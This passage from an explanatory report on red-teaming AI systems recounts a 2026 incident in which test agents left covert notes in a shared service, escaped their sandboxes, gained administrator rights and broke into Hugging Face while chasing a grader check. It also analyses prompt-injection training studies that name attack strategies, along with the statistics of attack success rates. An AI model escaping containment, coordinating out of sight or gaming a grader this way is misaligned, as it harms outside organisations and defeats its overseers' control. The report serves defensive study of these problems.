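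Neither study had one model attack a design that another had proposed, so applying the results to red teaming is an inference. The inference is strongest for exercises on paper, where the attacker has only its own ideas. An attacker that can run tests also learns from the system. If the second model can read the mail server's records, it will see messages from the contact form even if it would not have thought of them. Giving the attacking model access to logs and a working copy of the system may help more than choosing a model from a different company.

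### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent that can break out of its assigned layer can also escape the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. Because agents sometimes need to install software, the sandboxes could connect to Artifactory, an internal service with internet access that downloaded software packages and stored copies. The isolation therefore depended on agents being able to use Artifactory only for packages.

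The trouble started in training runs two months earlier. The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, which created a message board. | No response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. | An internal team saw signs of this around the same time, but their significance did not reach the leaders of incident response. |
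| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights over Artifactory. | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They advised that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents put Artifactory out of action. | Staff took it offline, removed the shared login and blocked the known routes. |
| 7–8 July | Agents built a new message board and reached the internet through another unknown flaw. | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July. |
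| 10–13 July | Agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them, with further flaws, to break into the company. | No response |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. | An alert started an investigation. OpenAI stopped the runs, informed Hugging Face and published its role. |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

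The agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent got its answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't contain. Some other agents saw what was happening on the message board and declined to take part.

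OpenAI's repair in early July removed several links but left the agents connected to a service that could reach the internet. Within about a day of the restart, they had found another way through it. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak left a similar gap in Copilot. Material left over from one test can also help attackers in the next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model in a separate run that found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login.

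The tests also ran without protections that OpenAI uses in its products, partly because the aim was to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

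OpenAI made changes at several layers:

- It is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes, and has built network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised service doesn't open the way to the internet.
- It is using its own models to attack the isolation continuously.
- It requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
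- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI also locked away the research model that had caused most of the damage, and reported the Artifactory flaws to the service's developer.

Other testers had similar accidents that summer. Kelley (2026) reports in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* that three Claude models received internet access by mistake during security tests and attacked outside systems. OpenAI (2026) describes two more cases involving its own models. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had listed which simulated networks they could attack, but had not told them what else they could do online. At Irregular, a wrong setting connected a supposedly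 isolated test to the internet, which let the model break into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target.

In October, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing such sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. A company that has an agent attack a copy of its office assistant faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Before the agent starts, someone who didn't build the copy should try to reach the real mail server and the real bank account from inside it.

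## What does a result prove, and what does finding nothing prove?

One working attack disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It's much harder to tell from a result how often attacks would succeed, whether one design is safer than another, or how many flaws remain. People usually judge these things by the attack success rate.

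### What an attack success rate measures

As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the attack success rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attack achieves, rather than the share of attacks that work. The attacker may get many attempts at each goal. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts.

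In a published comparison, two jailbreaking methods succeeded 89 and 31 per cent of the time against the same model, but the first had sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the second had produced only one. Chouldechova and colleagues tried sending harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88 per cent on this model, while sending each request once, unaltered, had succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The two studies judged answers differently, so 83 and 88 per cent aren't strictly comparable, but simple repetition seems to account for much of what the jailbreaks achieved.

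Two systems with the same attack success rate for single attempts can also differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose two assistants each obey 20 per cent of hidden instructions at the first attempt. One always obeys the same fifth of the instructions and no others, while the other has a one-in-five chance of obeying any instruction at each attempt. After 20 attempts at each instruction, the first assistant will have obeyed 20 per cent of them at least once, and the second about 99 per cent.

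The judge is another source of error. In most studies a program decides whether an answer counts as a success, and on average

measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures miscounted

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and a judge labels each attack a success or a failure. For the first system, the judge labels 76 per cent of the successes correctly and counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46 per cent. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent, which gives a measured rate of 60 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems, yet the second looks less safe. Something similar has happened in practice, when two kinds of judge often labelled a harmless response peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

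The test cases need checking too. One study reported success rates above 80 per cent for "political activities" on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

A result depends on the attacker's effort even when the judge and the test cases are sound. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks succeeded 13 per cent of the time when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34 per cent of the time against the same model with the full budget of queries. In *AutoDojo*, two automated attack tools also did better against nearly every defence once they had as much training as their own developers had used.

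None of these corrections would reveal a layer that nobody attacked, such as the website in the train fare attack on the office assistant. When researchers calculate a rate by multiplying figures for separate steps, as in Cascade, the rate also does not account for any step they left out.

### The PIPETTE study

Developers often collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection gives a better defence, using two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever an injection makes the target agent carry out the attacker's task. Both tools attacked the same agents on the same 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

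PISmith produced 7,132 working injections against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and broke 69 per cent of the tasks at least once. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 against the same agent and broke 33 per cent. PISmith was also more efficient, since its settings gave it about 16,000 attempts, compared with about 32,000 for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained agents on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to act as it would have if the injection weren't there. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's. They used both methods on two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, which made four setups.

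Each trained agent then faced three attacks that were not used in its training, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. One attack used fixed text, and the other two rewrote their injections up to about 250 times in response to the agent's actions. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
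|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15%) | 8 (20%) | 2 (5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks, and the fourth, 19 against 11, is still modest evidence. If the two agents were equally robust, a gap of eight tasks or more would occur by chance about one time in ten, treating the results as two separate samples of 40. The two Llama-8B rows are little help in judging the effect of collection size, because the tools collected almost the same number of injections for that model (1,783 and 1,671). The results therefore don't establish that a larger collection makes a defence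 worse, but they are a reason to doubt that it makes a defence better, since PISmith's extra 2,850 injections against Qwen3-4B improved the result by one task at best.

The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attackers would succeed on ordinary tasks.

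He et al. suggest that the tools kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished or disguising the attacker's order as an item on the agent's own to-do list. Once a strategy works, a tool gets as much reward for repeating it on the next task as for finding a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy their variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent that trains on thousands of such variations may learn to resist a few strategies and remain vulnerable to others.

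To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and condensed the descriptions into a short dictionary of basic strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks the tools had not produced. The grade should rise as long as a tool keeps finding relevant new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE's attack tool gets an extra reward for successful injections that its dictionary explains poorly, and its grade reached about 0.60.

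PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, at 8,299 injections, and its collections gave the most robust agents in all four setups. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The results fit the explanation, but the researchers accept that they haven't shown that a lack of variety is the only cause. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. PIPETTE's tool also attacked 12 tasks at each training step while the other tools attacked four, which may have helped it find more strategies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit from rewarding new strategies. It uses the same kind of dictionary and also builds on RL-Hammer, so it adds only limited independent support.

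A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent gives up easily on any task, including the attacker's. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, attackers hijacked Llama-8B in only 6 of the 40 tasks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40 to 15 per cent. PIPETTE's own training method, which also guides the agent's individual steps, avoided this drop.

### What a report should record

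Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that when a company advertises that it has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers can't tell how many were really the same attack. Counting causes instead would help, where two attacks share a cause if one repair would stop both. Researchers who look for bugs in ordinary software already do something similar. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) measures AI agents by the number of different crashes they can cause, and a server replays every input to confirm the crash. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, and records their severity and whether testers can reproduce them.

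A cross-layer exercise needs a few more entries, because its findings may involve several weaknesses with different owners. A report on the office assistant might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Layers covered | Model 80 hours, website and mail 30, finance procedures 10. Nobody attacked the hardware. |
| Distinct causes | 412 successful emails, with three causes |
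| Links in each chain | Train fare: the form's internal address (marketing), the label "colleague" (application team), unchecked small claims (finance) |
| Attacker's cost and access | Two days to find, with the finance rules in hand. A few minutes and a web browser to repeat. |
| Result after repair | The original attack fails, three days of new attacks found no variant, and honest claims still go through |

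The first entry should list the layers that nobody attacked, because readers will otherwise assume that the exercise covered them. Listing the links in an attack chain helps a company choose which one to repair, but the number of links is a poor measure of difficulty, because a chain with three easy links may take an attacker less effort than a single difficult flaw.

The last entry needs new attacks as well as the old ones. He and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5 per cent of the time, but one of the attacks that adapt to the agent succeeded on 30 per cent of the 40 hard tasks. Part of that gap exists because those tasks were harder. Training can also create weaknesses that the original model did not have, and PIPETTE would miss these because it collects attacks only once, before training.

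Companies could publish most of these entries without describing any attack. In 1974 Karger and Schell complained that the owners of penetrated systems kept the details secret. They thought secrecy did little to stop a skilled attacker and made it harder for engineers to learn from one another.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Suppose two teams attack the same design separately. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 4 on both lists, so together they found 18. Ecologists use numbers like these to estimate animal populations, with a method called capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

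Applied to faults, the reasoning is that the second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it also found a third of all the faults in the design, its 10 faults are a third of 30:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

About 12 faults would then remain. The estimate is rough when the overlap is this small. With 3 faults in common the total would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that the second team is as good at finding the first team's faults as at finding the others. Teams from different layers are not. The specialists from the miss-probability model make the problem clear. Suppose a design has 100 faults, half in the model and half in the software, and each specialist finds 80 per cent of the faults in their own layer and 10 per cent of those in the other. Each finds 45 faults on average, and the formula then gives these results:

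| Pair | In common | Found in all | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model specialists | 32.5 | 57.5 | 5 | 42.5 |
| One model and one software specialist | 8 | 82 | 171 | 18 |

The two model specialists find mostly the same faults, so the estimate is that few remain. The mixed pair finds far more faults, but its overlap is small, so the estimate is that most are still undiscovered. A company that trusted these estimates would be more confident after the worse review. Negative covariance makes mixed pairs effective, but it also makes the teams overlap less than they would if they found faults independently, so the estimate comes out too high. If the two lists have no faults in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

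In a cross-layer exercise, the teams' findings overlap little because the organiser sent them to different layers, so the small overlap is poor evidence that many faults remain. A company that wants an estimate could send two separate teams to each layer and add up the estimates for each layer. Two model specialists would each find 40 of the 50 model faults, with 32 in common, and the formula would correctly give 50. This approach doubles the number of teams, and the estimate will still tend to be too low because some faults in a layer are harder to find than others. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither team could find, including combinations of faults across layers if each team sees only one layer.

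The teams must also keep their lists secret from each other until both are complete, and the company must compare the lists by cause. Two teams will almost never write the same malicious email, so matching the lists by email would show hardly any overlap and make the estimate far too high.

### When the attackers find nothing

Suppose the designers send the office assistant 300 malicious emails and none works. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The designers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

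The limit applies only to emails drawn in the same way as those 300, and only if the trials are independent. If all 300 are variations on six strategies, the designers may have closer to six independent trials than to 300. Six trials without a success are compatible with a success rate as high as 39 per cent.

A rate just below 1 per cent may not be reassuring either. An attacker who sends another 300 emails of the same kind, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

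Sometimes the attackers fail because their tools aren't working. *RAISED* (2026), a study of another way to train agents against prompt injection, tried the attack tool PISmith against several defended models. PISmith improves by learning which injections succeed, but in most cases none did, so it couldn't improve. The paper warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A simple check is to have the same attackers first try a version with its protections switched off, or with a planted flaw they don't know about. If they fail there too, their failure against the finished design is only weak evidence that it is secure.

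A red team can also stop too early. The first attacks on STACK's strongest filter all failed, and CAISI's team at first thought the software flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences against prompt injection looked effective when their developers first reported them but did much worse against more varied attacks.

Karger and Schell objected more generally to relying on such tests. A "tiger team", their term for experts who attack a system to test it, can find vulnerabilities but can never prove that there are none, because a claim of security covers every possible attack and a team can try only some of them. Attackers had repeatedly broken into the leading operating systems of the time, and Karger and Schell did not believe that patches could make those systems secure.

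They wanted designers to build systems around a reference monitor, a combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt a program makes to use data. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to be proved correct. Existing operating systems were far too large and complex for such a proof. The attack on Multics was partly meant to find out whether Multics could be rebuilt around a reference monitor.

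The objection is correct, but a proof doesn't remove the need for testing. The proofs of CompCert and IronFleet depended on assumptions about other software, some of which were false. For the office assistant, a proof would also have to cover what the finance department does when it is busy. To decide whether to use the assistant, the company still needs some idea of how likely a serious flaw is. Karger and Schell faced a similar decision about Multics. They concluded that it was not secure enough for open use, but that its design was much better than its competitors' and that the Air Force could use it where every user had at least a Secret clearance.

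A failed attack can help with such decisions even though it proves nothing. If the attackers never report a flaw that isn't there, then

odds of a flaw afterwards = odds beforehand × chance that the attackers would have missed it

Suppose a design has a 50 per cent chance of containing one serious flaw, equally likely to be in the model or the software. If two model specialists find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 30 per cent, because they would miss such a flaw 42.5 per cent of the time. If one model specialist and one software specialist find nothing, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

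The same formula shows why access matters. Attackers who can read the code and switch off the filters are less likely to miss a flaw, so their finding nothing is stronger evidence that there is no flaw. An outside team that spends a week guessing at the finance department's rules may well miss one, so its finding nothing should make the company only slightly more confident in the design.

Companies usually have to guess the chance that the attackers missed a flaw, since few have measured it. But if nobody examined the contact form or anything connected to it, the attackers were certain to miss any flaw there, so the exercise doesn't change the odds that the form is open to abuse.
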